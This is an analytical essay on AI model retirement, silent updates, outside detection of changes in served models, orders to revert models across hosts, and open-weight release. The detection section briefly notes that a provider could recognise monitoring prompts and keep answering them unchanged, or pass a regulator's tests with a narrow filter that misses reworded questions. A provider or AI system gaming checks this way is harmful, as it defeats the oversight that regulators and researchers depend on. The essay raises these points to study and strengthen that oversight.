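*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined how software projects responded to retirements. Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for commits (saved changes to a project's files) from January 2024 to September 2026. The search found 22,555 commits that named a retired model or service alongside words such as "migrate" or "deprecated". Kim matched 5,139 of them to official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of these commits, 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down.

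Two people then read a sample of 300 matched commits and found that 62% were real moves away from a retired model. The rest included updates to lists of models and moves to that model. After adjusting for these errors, Kim estimated that 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date, with an error range of 79% to 84%, compared with 72% before the adjustment. The median migration came 39 days after shutdown, more than five months after the announcement.

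Popular projects were late as often as obscure ones. Projects also improved little with experience. Among 85 that went through at least two retirements, the share that was late was 73% both times, though fixes for the later retirement came sooner after the shutdown.

When a model becomes unavailable, features that depend on it usually stop working and show an error message. But in 8% of the genuine migrations in the sample, the software had hidden the failure. One app for identifying animal breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time, with no sign to users that anything had broken.

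The median migration changed only two files and added 14 lines of code, and projects that only sent prompts to a model typically added six. Projects with a customised model had to add nearly 700 lines, because a customised model stops working when its base model is retired. In 94% of cases someone had to edit the program, not just its settings. Simple projects were late at least as often as complicated ones, which suggests that many people didn't notice the deadline or didn't treat it as urgent. Several learned of the retirement from an error message. Kim points out that a warning email goes to the person who opened the account, and that person may be a contractor who has since left.

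Among migrations that named a new model, only 8% switched to another provider, and another 16% added a second provider while keeping the first. Customers whose software had broken were no more likely to leave than others. Kim concludes that a developer would lose little business by giving longer notice. But since developers also lose little business by giving short notice, one that gives customers 60 days has no commercial reason to give them more.

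### Whether longer notice prevents late migrations

Customers with more notice migrated late less often. After Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, 89% of migrations were late. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a service for building chatbots, and 13% of migrations were late. Overall, 66% of OpenAI migrations and 64% of Google migrations were late.

Kim used a logistic regression to estimate the effect of notice, leaving out Google because it doesn't publish its announcement dates. The regression works with odds, the late share divided by the share on time. If 80% of migrations are late, the odds are 80 to 20, or 4. For a notice of N days, Kim's adjusted estimate is:

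ln(odds of a late migration) = a − 1.36 × ln(N)

The constant *a* sets the general level. Doubling N raises ln(N) by ln(2), or 0.693, so it multiplies the odds by e^(−1.36 × 0.693), which is about 0.39. If 89% of migrations are late with 60 days' notice, the formula gives:

| Notice | Odds of a late migration | Late share |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 8.1 | 89% |
| 120 days | 3.2 | 76% |
| 240 days | 1.2 | 55% |

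The same curve gives 41% for a year's notice, far above the 13% for the Assistants API, so something besides notice probably helped with the API. Leaving it meant rewriting part of a program, whereas replacing a model often means changing a name. Kim suggests that the bigger job may have encouraged people to plan ahead.

Excluding the Assistants API, the case for long notice is much less clear. OpenAI gave 179 to 234 days' notice for five other retirements in the study, and the late share ranged from 59% to 97%, compared with 79% to 98% for Anthropic's much shorter notices. Kim had only 13 retirements to compare, and the correlation across them could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

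The regression looks more certain than this because it uses more than 2,000 commits, but all the commits about the same retirement had the same notice length. Notice length is also confounded with provider, since Anthropic's notices were nearly all shorter than OpenAI's and the two companies may have different kinds of customers. When Kim added Google, using assumed notice periods, the coefficient shrank to −0.95, meaning that doubling the notice would only about halve the odds. Longer notice probably does reduce late migrations, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 0.39.

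A late commit does not necessarily mean there was an outage, since a project may have stopped using a model in time and tidied its code months later. The two readers classed 40% of the genuine late migrations in the sample as repairs to a working service, 45% as planned changes that mentioned no failure, and 14% as tidying. The search also missed private code, abandoned projects and anyone who switched without naming the old model.

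The timing of the fixes is better evidence that short, firm deadlines break things. In the week after each of three Claude retirements with about 60 days' notice, programmers made 25 times as many fixes as in a typical week before it. The Assistants API shutdown only doubled the number.

### Research on retired models

Retirement also makes it harder for outsiders to check findings about a model. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to extract model names from 61,077 medical research abstracts. Human readers checked 50 results and found the extraction was 96% accurate. The analysis covers 8,931 mentions of the 50 most common models, in 5,242 papers.

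In 41.6% of the mentions, the model's retirement date was no later than two years after the paper's publication. In 256 cases, the model was retired before the paper came out. Of the 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a third came out after Anthropic had retired it.

The share is probably higher now. When the researchers compiled their dates, GPT-4o had no retirement date, so the roughly 1,300 papers that used it counted as safe. OpenAI has since scheduled two GPT-4o snapshots for retirement on 14 January 2027, including the one Wolfrath and colleagues used to read the abstracts.

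The study measured whether models would remain available, not whether anyone had tried and failed to repeat the work. But losing old models makes corrections harder to verify. Suppose a hospital's researchers find that a model gives worse advice to older patients, and the developer replies that the next version has fixed this. Outsiders can test the new version, but once the old one is gone they can't repeat the original finding or measure the improvement themselves. Wolfrath and colleagues want journals to require the exact snapshot name, and they recommend open-weight models for work that others will need to repeat years later.

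Anthropic's commitment to preserve weights could partly solve this. The company says it will keep the weights of retired models for the long term, and the software lifecycle tracker endoflife.date describes the commitment as covering publicly released models. Anthropic also hopes to make past models available again at some point, and lists researchers' loss of access among the downsides of retirement.

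Anthropic's commitment also covers the models' own possible interests. Before retiring Claude Sonnet 3.6, the company interviewed it as a pilot and kept a record. Anthropic says its answers were generally neutral about retirement and included requests for a standard interview process and more help for users attached to particular models. The company then wrote a standard protocol and published a support page for people changing models.

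Keeping the weights allows Anthropic to restore an old model if a newer one proves worse, or to let investigators test the old one after a complaint, but it doesn't give anyone outside the company the right to demand either. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated computing capacity so that they can use a model after its shutdown date, but a small research group probably couldn't afford it. Some hosts also run a model for longer than its developer does.

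### Who sets the balance

Long notice before a snapshot is retired protects businesses whose software might otherwise break, but it also delays the correction for anyone the snapshot harms. The best notice period depends on how much harm the fault does.

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 business customers all use a snapshot until it closes, and each late migration costs $10,000. The shares of customers who migrate late come from the regression example above. A minor fault in the snapshot does $10,000 of harm a day to other people, and a serious one does $50,000.

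| Notice | Cost of late migrations ($ million) | Total cost with a minor fault ($ million) | Total cost with a serious fault ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 8.9 | 9.5 | 11.9 |
| 120 days | 7.6 | 8.8 | 13.6 |
| 240 days | 5.5 | 7.9 | 17.5 |

A 240-day notice period costs society the least with the minor fault but the most with the serious one. In reality, some customers would leave early, which would reduce the harm during a long notice period.

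The companies' standard notice periods depend on the type of model, not on what is wrong with it. However, OpenAI can retire a model sooner for safety or compliance reasons, and Microsoft, which hosts other companies' models, reserves the right to retire a model on an emergency basis if it finds a security or compliance problem. In each case the company decides whether a fault is serious enough to justify an exception.

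Developers make routine retirements mostly because of their own costs. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones. In an email that a customer posted as *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI gave better reliability and simpler model selection as the reasons for a round of retirements in 2026.

By the time a developer retires a version, it usually has little revenue to lose. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily switch between models. Developers announced a version's retirement a median of 11 months after release, when its share of revenue was about a fortieth of its peak, and stopped serving it after 16 months. The market was growing so fast that a version with a tiny share could still have many users. Customers with large, carefully tested systems, who are rare on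 OpenRouter, probably switch more slowly.

Some measures would ease the conflict without favouring either side. Kim suggests including a warning in the model's responses that running software can detect, and adding automatic checks that stop programmers from releasing code that names a model close to retirement. OpenAI now publishes shutdown dates in a machine-readable format. A provider can also close an old model to new customers early, as Google Cloud does a month before retirement, so that fewer people start depending on it while existing customers still get their full notice. With these measures, a developer could shorten the notice for a harmful snapshot and break less software.

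Customers and the people a model affects may also want different things. The airline from the earlier example, whose chatbot reliably pushes vouchers, would want to keep its pinned snapshot for as long as possible if a newer model might tell passengers unprompted that they can get a refund. Passengers would be better off if the snapshot were retired early, but they get no notice of retirements and have nobody to ask for an earlier one.

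Even paying customers have to accept the developer's decision about when to retire a model. In October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would retire its remaining dated snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although it promises six months for generally available models. OpenAI lists the retirement dates without giving a reason, so customers can't tell whether it was responding to a safety problem or wanted the computing capacity back.

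## Unannounced changes and models served by several hosts

A business that pins a model snapshot has to trust that the provider won't change what it serves under that name. Similarly, anyone who hears that a company has corrected a fault in a model can question the model and read its answers, but can't see which weights, system prompt or filters produced them.

A *silent update* changes a served model's behaviour without the provider publicly tying the change to a named version and date. It may be harmless maintenance or even a correction. But if outsiders can't tell which version they are using, they can't check whether a promised correction has reached them.

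### The Silent Updates Scorecard

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine developers on 29 questions about how they disclose changes, such as whether customers can pin an exact version and whether the changelog describes changes in behaviour as well as new releases. Developers earned points only for what an outsider could confirm from public documents or ordinary API access. The average was 16.4 points out of 37, or 44%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8.

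Most of these companies publish safety tests, and seven of the nine give numerical results. But an outsider could not match a served model to its safety evaluation at any of the nine. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while API customers use dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card doesn't specify which snapshot produced which results. Anthropic came closest, because its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company tested the final released snapshot. Even then, a customer's only evidence that this snapshot is answering is the API's label.

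Chatbots are even more opaque. Seven of the developers run one, and none disclosed which snapshot it used. A regulator who sees a chatbot give a dangerous answer therefore can't tell whether businesses using the API are getting the same model. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten documented releases in nineteen months, so a complaint that mentions only the alias could concern any of them.

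Independent testing could make up for some of this, but six of the nine developers have terms that may restrict it. Cohere's terms prohibit benchmarking (measuring models on standard tests). The other five restrict competitive uses in wording that could cover benchmarking. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause in July 2025, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. A university researcher probably runs less risk than a direct rival, but still depends on the company's tolerance.

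One person assigned all the scores. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported them but did not score the companies independently, so small differences in the ranking mean little. The zeros are more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples to each one. A zero means they found no public evidence of a practice, so the company may still keep good records internally.

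### Identifiers that outsiders could check

One host, Replicate, already does better by identifying each deployment with a *content hash*, a string of characters calculated from the deployed files that changes if the files change. A researcher who records the hash during a test can request the same version months later, because Replicate keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall treat this as proof that a commercial service can offer fixed, verifiable versions. The researcher still has to trust Replicate to run the files that match the hash.

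A stronger method, *attestation*, would remove much of that need for trust. The model would run in a protected part of the computer's hardware, which would sign each answer along with a record of the exact weights and settings used. Outsiders could check the signature without seeing the weights. But *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that attestation needs the provider's cooperation and a system for managing the signing keys, which the AI industry doesn't yet have.

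OpenAI has offered a much weaker identifier, a "system fingerprint" that comes with some API answers and is meant to identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same request 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026. The most stable dated snapshot returned 37 different fingerprints, and another returned 163. A fingerprint may also change with the hardware or serving software, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI altered the snapshots' weights. But a customer can't use a code that changes so often to tell whether the model is still the one they tested. OpenAI's documentation now marks the field as deprecated.

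### How outsiders detect a change

Without a reliable identifier, outsiders can look for changes in the model's answers. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Before choosing each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, and Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these to monitor a model:

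1. They send the letter "x" and request a single token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens.
2. They repeat the request and average the log probability of each token, because the values vary slightly with the load on the server.
3. They do the same later and measure how far the averages have moved.

If *n* is the number of tokens, and *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the earlier and later averages for token *i*, the size of the shift is:

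S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Suppose the averages for two tokens move from −0.7 to −0.9 and from −1.2 to −0.8. Then S is (0.2 + 0.4) / 2, or 0.3. To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers shuffle all the readings into two random groups, recalculate S, and repeat this many times. If the shuffled groups rarely differ by as much as 0.3, the model or something around it has probably changed.

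In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. For more than four months, the researchers monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider. They set a high threshold to avoid false alarms and found 37 suspected changes.

They had no way to confirm these from outside. When they asked four companies about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

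Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. The published weights of these models are fixed, but a host can still change the software, the hardware or the way it stores the weights. The number is high partly because about four-fifths of the monitored endpoints belonged to companies that mainly serve open-weight models. Those companies still had about four times as many suspected changes per year of monitoring as OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure. This comparison is rough because OpenAI, xAI and Azure had only three suspected changes in total.

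The main limitation of log-probability tracking is that most APIs don't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, only 23% of the endpoints that responded returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative that needs only the text of the answer. It costs more than log-probability tracking, but about a thirtieth as much as the next-best method that works from text alone.

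It relies on *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely reply. The researchers set the model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses tokens, to zero, so it should always choose the most likely token. But when two tokens are almost tied, rounding and small variations on the server can change which one it chooses, so the same prompt gets different answers. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, and the prompt then gets the same answer every time.

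To find border inputs, the researchers send many short prompts three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. They record 50 answers to each of five border inputs, then periodically send each one three more times and compare. A single input would give many false alarms, because if two tokens are exactly tied, three answers will match by chance a quarter of the time (2 × ½ × ½ × ½). All five inputs will give three matching answers in the same check only about once in a thousand checks ((¼)⁵).

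The researchers searched 131 endpoints and found border inputs on 78% of them. They had already monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier group for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The host Together AI had announced one of these in its changelog. On 29 January 2026, it began redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. A customer who hadn't read the changelog would have been using a different model under the old name. Detecting this announced change is good evidence that the method works.

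Both methods depend on settings that a provider can remove. The newest version of Anthropic's API no longer accepts a temperature setting, so outsiders can't use border inputs there as the researchers did. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring answers of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes one-token checks impossible there. The companies may have made these changes for reasons unrelated to monitoring.

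### What a detected change can and cannot show

These methods can show roughly when something changed, but not what changed or whether the change was an improvement. Suppose a model has been recommending dangerous doses of a painkiller, and its developer announces a repair. If a monitor detects a change that day, the developer may have retrained the model or only moved it to new chips. To find out whether the advice is now safe, a researcher has to ask the model about doses again, in many different wordings, and compare its answers with ones saved before the repair.

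The absence of an alarm does not prove that nothing has changed, either. A new filter that acts only on questions about medicines would not affect the answer to "x". A provider could also recognise the monitoring requests and keep answering them as before. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest using some public test prompts, so that others can repeat the check, and some secret ones that change over time. If a change shows up only on the secret prompts, the provider may have adapted to the public ones.

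Cheap monitoring is still useful because it shows researchers when to run more expensive tests. It can also reveal faults the company has missed. In 2025, infrastructure bugs made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, as Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues recount.

### The same model on different hosts

A correction that outsiders can verify on the developer's own service may still not reach customers on other services. Anthropic runs several of the platforms that offer Claude, but Amazon runs Bedrock, and Google runs one of the two Claude services on Google Cloud. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the models on those two services. The table combines Anthropic's dates for Claude 3 Haiku with those in Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* and AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*.

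| Service | End date in 2026 | Days after Anthropic's date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | 20 April | 0 |
| Google Cloud, run by Google | 23 August | 125 |
| Amazon Bedrock, most regions | 10 September | 143 |
| Amazon Bedrock, five other regions | 13 November | 207 |
| Amazon Bedrock, Canada | 27 November | 221 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is in the same position now. Anthropic retired it on 30 November 2026, but AWS lists it until 8 April 2027. Some customers may be able to keep a model even longer, because AWS allows private agreements between a customer and the developer.

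If Claude 3 Haiku had turned out to have a serious fault, retiring it from Anthropic's own API would have left it in use on Bedrock for months. Anthropic could presumably ask Amazon to act sooner in an emergency, but the published schedules don't indicate whether Amazon would have to agree.

Two hosts can also serve the same model in different ways. By default, Azure puts a content filter around OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API doesn't apply. A host may store each weight with less numerical precision, which saves memory but can alter the answers. Together AI discloses the format it uses for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq serves the same weights without disclosing its format. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI published this information.

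These differences limit how far a correction spreads. If the developer adds a filter to its own service, customers of other hosts don't benefit. If the developer retrains the model, each host has to install the new weights.

### What an order to revert a model would have to name

Suppose a regulator has the legal power to correct the model that recommends dangerous doses, here called model X. The fault appeared after an update in March, so the regulator orders the developer to "revert model X". The developer could restore an older version in its chatbot and plausibly claim to have complied, while the faulty version stayed in use through the API and on two cloud platforms.

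A model's name doesn't identify a fixed system. Ristea and Mavroudis give the example of Grok's sexualised images. Even after regulators acted, it remained unclear which version had produced the images and which version xAI had later replaced it with.

To bind every copy in service, the order would need to settle several points:

| Point to settle | What the order would have to name |
|---|---|
| The faulty version | Its snapshot identifier or, for a chatbot with no published snapshot, the service and the dates of the harmful answers |
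| The replacement | A particular earlier version that tests have shown to be free of the fault |
| The parts to restore | Weights, system prompt, filters, router and connected tools |
| The names in use | Every alias and product that leads to the faulty version |
| The companies that must act | The developer, each host, and customers with private access or customised copies |
| The places and the deadline | Every region where the faulty version is available, and a date for each |
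| The proof | Internal records, a content hash or attestation where available, and test results from before and after |

The regulator could easily order the wrong parts restored. If the March update changed only a filter, going back to February's weights would achieve nothing. If it changed the weights, combining the February weights with today's prompt and filters would produce a system that nobody has tested. The regulator would need to specify the complete earlier configuration, which is recorded only in the company's files, so it would have to demand those records either before issuing the order or as part of it.

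An order also needs to name the right companies. AWS customers, for example, can get Claude through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates, or through Bedrock, which Amazon operates. An order covering only the services that Anthropic operates would miss Bedrock. The regulator could tell Anthropic to pass the instruction on, but addressing the order to Amazon as well would be safer. A host that never offered the February version would have to obtain it or withdraw the model. Customised copies are harder to find, because customers may have given them names that don't include "model X".

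Alternatively, the regulator could prohibit the behaviour without naming a version. An order that no service using model X may recommend more than the licensed dose would apply whatever snapshot, filter or precision the service used. It would still have to bind each host, and somebody would have to test every service. A company might also pass the tests with a narrow filter that catches the regulator's questions but misses rewordings of them. A better order would probably prohibit the behaviour, identify the versions already known to be faulty, and require the developer to list every host and customer it has supplied with those versions.

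An order to stop a model needs much less detail than an order to correct one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) refers to the two suspended models as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and those names were enough for Anthropic to disable both for all its customers. *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned with a new safety classifier under the same name. A later order to restore "Fable 5" would have to specify whether the service should include that classifier.

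Even a carefully written order works only if someone can list the companies running the model. A developer can do this if it supplies the weights to a few hosts under contract, but not if it has published them for anyone to download.

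## Open-weight release and the loss of the power to withdraw

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the power to withdraw it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional" because the owner of a closed model can publish it later, but nobody can close an open one. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes leading open-weight models, helped produce the framework, so the concern is shared by at least one developer that releases such models.

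The developer usually starts a release by uploading the weight files to a platform such as Hugging Face. People download them, and some post copies, called mirrors, elsewhere. Others fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples, and publish the result under a new name. Companies also install copies on private servers. As *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out, the developer may neither see nor influence any of this.

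The size of the largest models slows their spread. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Most people have to use a model that big through a host, so a regulator could reach many of them by ordering a few hosts to drop it. But the research group Epoch AI lists among its findings, in *Open-weight models*, that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best AI within a year.

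After release, the developer still has a few options:

- It can delist the model by deleting its own page and files. New users then have to find a mirror.
- It can ask platforms and hosts to remove their copies. They may refuse, and they have no access to copies on private machines.
- It can change the licence for later versions. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 is irrevocable, so anyone may go on using the version already released. Some stricter licences end if a user breaks their terms, but the developer has to find that user and probably go to court.
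- It can publish a corrected or better successor. The host of a closed model can give every customer a fix at once, whereas Tse and colleagues note that a fix to an open model helps only if the people running it choose to adopt it.

None of these recalls a copy. Releasing a good successor probably does the most to reduce use of the old version, since many people will switch to a better model. But someone who likes the old version because of its fault has no reason to switch.

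### Two models that their developers deleted

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM-2 under terms that let anyone copy and share it. They deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. Later that month, *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models* (ethanc8, 2024) listed some of the copies but warned that they might not be identical to the originals. The model remained available after the deletion, but people could no longer check the copies against the official files.

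The hosting company OctoAI had put WizardLM-2 online almost immediately and kept offering it after Microsoft deleted it. According to OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, customers could find the model under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", and the company planned to keep changing the model behind that name. OctoAI also published toxicity results, so an outside company supplied the test Microsoft had missed, although it had an interest in the outcome because it was offering the model to customers.

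Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 over a missed procedure, and nobody had shown that the model was harmful. There were much more serious reasons to remove Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that Runway created with funding from Stability AI. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found that a dataset used to train it contained hundreds of images of child sexual abuse. Offenders were also using open image generators to make new abuse images.

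The model disappeared from Hugging Face in August 2024, after more than 6 million downloads in a month. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), written by two campaigners who had been questioning the platforms, welcomed the removal as a triumph. Hugging Face told them it hadn't taken the model down and referred them to Runway, which did not reply. Another platform, Civitai, still offered the model and hundreds of others derived from it, and said it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

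Copies of Stable Diffusion v1.5 were back on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes one as a mirror of the deleted original, and *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, also on Hugging Face, describes another as an archive made after Runway took down its page.

The deletion caused trouble for ordinary users. Nair, a programmer who posted advice for them, explained that their software should still work if they had saved the model's files. Users whose software downloaded the files from Runway's page had to point it to another copy. Removing the best-known copy may also have reduced casual misuse, since many people take whatever the main page offers. But it would hardly have delayed anyone determined to make abuse images, who could use a saved copy or a mirror.

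### Making a model safer before release

Anyone who has downloaded a model can remove its built-in safeguards, so the developer needs protections that are hard to undo. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts the possible methods into five stages, from choosing the training data to monitoring the model after release. Some of the most encouraging results come from choosing the training data.

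In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that had never read about dangerous biology would be harder to misuse. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Before training, they used a keyword search to flag any document containing at least two terms from a list. Their strictest filter discarded every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the total. A milder filter used a small classifier to keep some harmless flagged documents in the last phase of training. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

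The researchers then tried to teach the missing material to the finished models. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times what models could withstand when their safeguards were added only after the main training. The filtering did no measurable damage to unrelated abilities.

Filtering has limits, though. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool, and no defence in the study survived an attack that combined this with further training. The models were also small, and their developers trained them only until the unfiltered one answered half the questions correctly on a four-choice biology test, where guessing would score a quarter. The method may work less well on a model with trillions of parameters that can infer what it hasn't read. Filtering also works by removing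 knowledge, so it may not prevent a fault such as sycophancy, which comes from how a model learns to treat people.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes two other methods as promising but early-stage: unlearning, which tries to erase particular knowledge from a trained model, and Tampering Attack Resistance, which adds defences meant to survive later changes. *Deep Ignorance* left Tampering Attack Resistance out of its comparison because earlier tests had found that it held up poorly against further training and made models less fluent.

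Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot had cut hacking data from the commercial model's training before releasing the weights. But K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the cuts probably limited what the new training added without removing the hacking knowledge already in K3. They also did not change the copies of K3 that people already had.

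### Releasing now or waiting

Economists have studied irreversible choices like this one since the 1970s. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. People can't restore a valley after flooding it, but if they preserve it, they can still build the dam later. Arrow and Fisher showed that the chance to learn more makes preservation worth more than a comparison of average costs and benefits suggests, even to someone who doesn't mind risk. Economists call this extra value *option value*. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

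Suppose a developer already serves a model from its own computers and has to decide whether to publish the weights now or in three months. If it waits, tests will show whether the model is dangerous, and it will publish only a safe one. Let:

- B₁ be the benefit of having the weights public during the three months, here $20 million;
- B₂ be the benefit of having them public afterwards, $100 million;
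- p be the chance that the model is dangerous, 20%;
- H be the harm that open copies of a dangerous model would do after the three months, $400 million.

The expected values, in millions of dollars, are:

Release now: B₁ + B₂ − pH = 20 + 100 − 80 = 40

Wait: (1 − p)B₂ = 0.8 × 100 = 80

Waiting is worth twice as much as releasing now. A developer that considered only releasing now or never releasing would publish, because never releasing is worth nothing and releasing now is worth more than that. In general, waiting is better than releasing now when p(H − B₂) > B₁, and here the left side is 60 and the right side is 20.

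If the developer could recall every copy, its best choice would be to publish now and withdraw the model after three months if it proved dangerous. That would be worth 20 + 80, or $100 million. Losing the power to withdraw therefore costs $20 million, even if the developer makes the best remaining choice, which is to wait.

These numbers are invented, but waiting remains the better choice unless one of them changes a lot. Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the others the same.

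| Assumption | Value in the example | Waiting is better only if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is dangerous | 20% | above about 7% |
| Chance that three months of tests reveal the danger | 100% | above 33% |
| Benefit lost during the three months | $20 million | below $60 million |
| Harm that this release would add | $400 million | above $200 million |

The last row matters when similar models are already available. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI found that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of biological risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* reports that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Another open model therefore gives an attacker little new capability. This is a reasonable defence of a single release, but every later developer can use it too,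 and it doesn't apply to the first developer to release such a model.

Even a short wait before releasing weights can produce useful information. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, American and British government testers published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). If the result had been alarming, Moonshot could still have kept the weights private.

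Moonshot left a similar gap in October. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model was available through the company's API on 23 October, with the weights promised by 4 November. In twelve days, testers can measure what a hosted model can do, but they can't find harms that build up over months of use. Without the weights, outsiders also can't fully test what people could turn the model into.

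Waiting to publish a model's weights can also leave customers unserved. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it didn't have enough computing capacity. Publishing the weights would let other companies serve the customers it was turning away.

A developer may also give too little weight to the harm, because most of it falls on other people. If it counts all the benefits but only a tenth of the harm, it will put H at $40 million, which is less than the later benefit of $100 million. It would then publish the model even if it were certain the model was dangerous.

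### The case for openness

The example assumes that whoever keeps the power to withdraw a model will use it well. Defenders of open weights have good reason to doubt this. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT over the objections of people who relied on it, and API customers lose access to working models when a developer wants the computing capacity for something else. With an open-weight model, the user decides when to stop using it. The UK's AI Security Institute stresses the dangers of open weights, but its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges that they offer a dependable base that providers can't change or deprecate.

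Governments can't easily take such a model away either. A newspaper that runs a model on its own machines can keep using it even if the developer's government orders the company to cut off foreign customers, or the newspaper's own government pressures the developer. A ministry that does the same can keep its citizens' data in the country. Tse and colleagues count this among the main benefits of openness, because it spreads the ability to develop and govern AI beyond a few powerful countries and laboratories. A state can still punish people for using a model or order hosts to remove it, but only after finding them.

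Open weights also let people make corrections that the developer won't. The insurer whose pinned model misread letters in Polish could train its own copy on Polish letters. Researchers could keep the exact version they tested, and some safety research is impossible without the weights.

But people can use that power only on their own copies. When IEEE Spectrum's writers asked Hugging Face why it hosted Stable Diffusion 1.5, the company said that it encouraged people to use Safe Stable Diffusion, which identifies and suppresses inappropriate images. This helps someone who wants to avoid such images, but it doesn't protect a child whose picture an offender is feeding into the original model. Likewise, if the airline ran its chatbot on an open-weight model, the passengers would still get vouchers, and they would have one fewer place to complain because the developer could no longer cut the airline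 off.

In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026), who founded the open-source website software Drupal, answers this by arguing that each company or person should be responsible for the choices they control. Model developers would be responsible for testing and for the decision to release, and platforms for showing where files came from. Companies that build products would be responsible for what those products are allowed to do, and users for deliberate misuse. Under these rules, the airline would be responsible for its own prompt, whichever model it used. Buytaert compares this with road safety, where carmakers certify their vehicles, drivers pass a test, and a bar can lose its licence.

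Buytaert would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence of two things:

- The release would make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools people can already get.
- Blocking it would meaningfully reduce that danger, and not just move the release to another country or website.

Catastrophic harm here means mass casualties or comparably systemic harm. Buytaert had seen no public evidence by July 2026 that any open-weight model had reached this point, but expected one to do so eventually. Rules for releasing models could also harm competition, because if only the largest companies can satisfy them, everyone else will come to depend on those companies. More than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights that summer, after reports that American officials had considered restricting the use of Chinese models.

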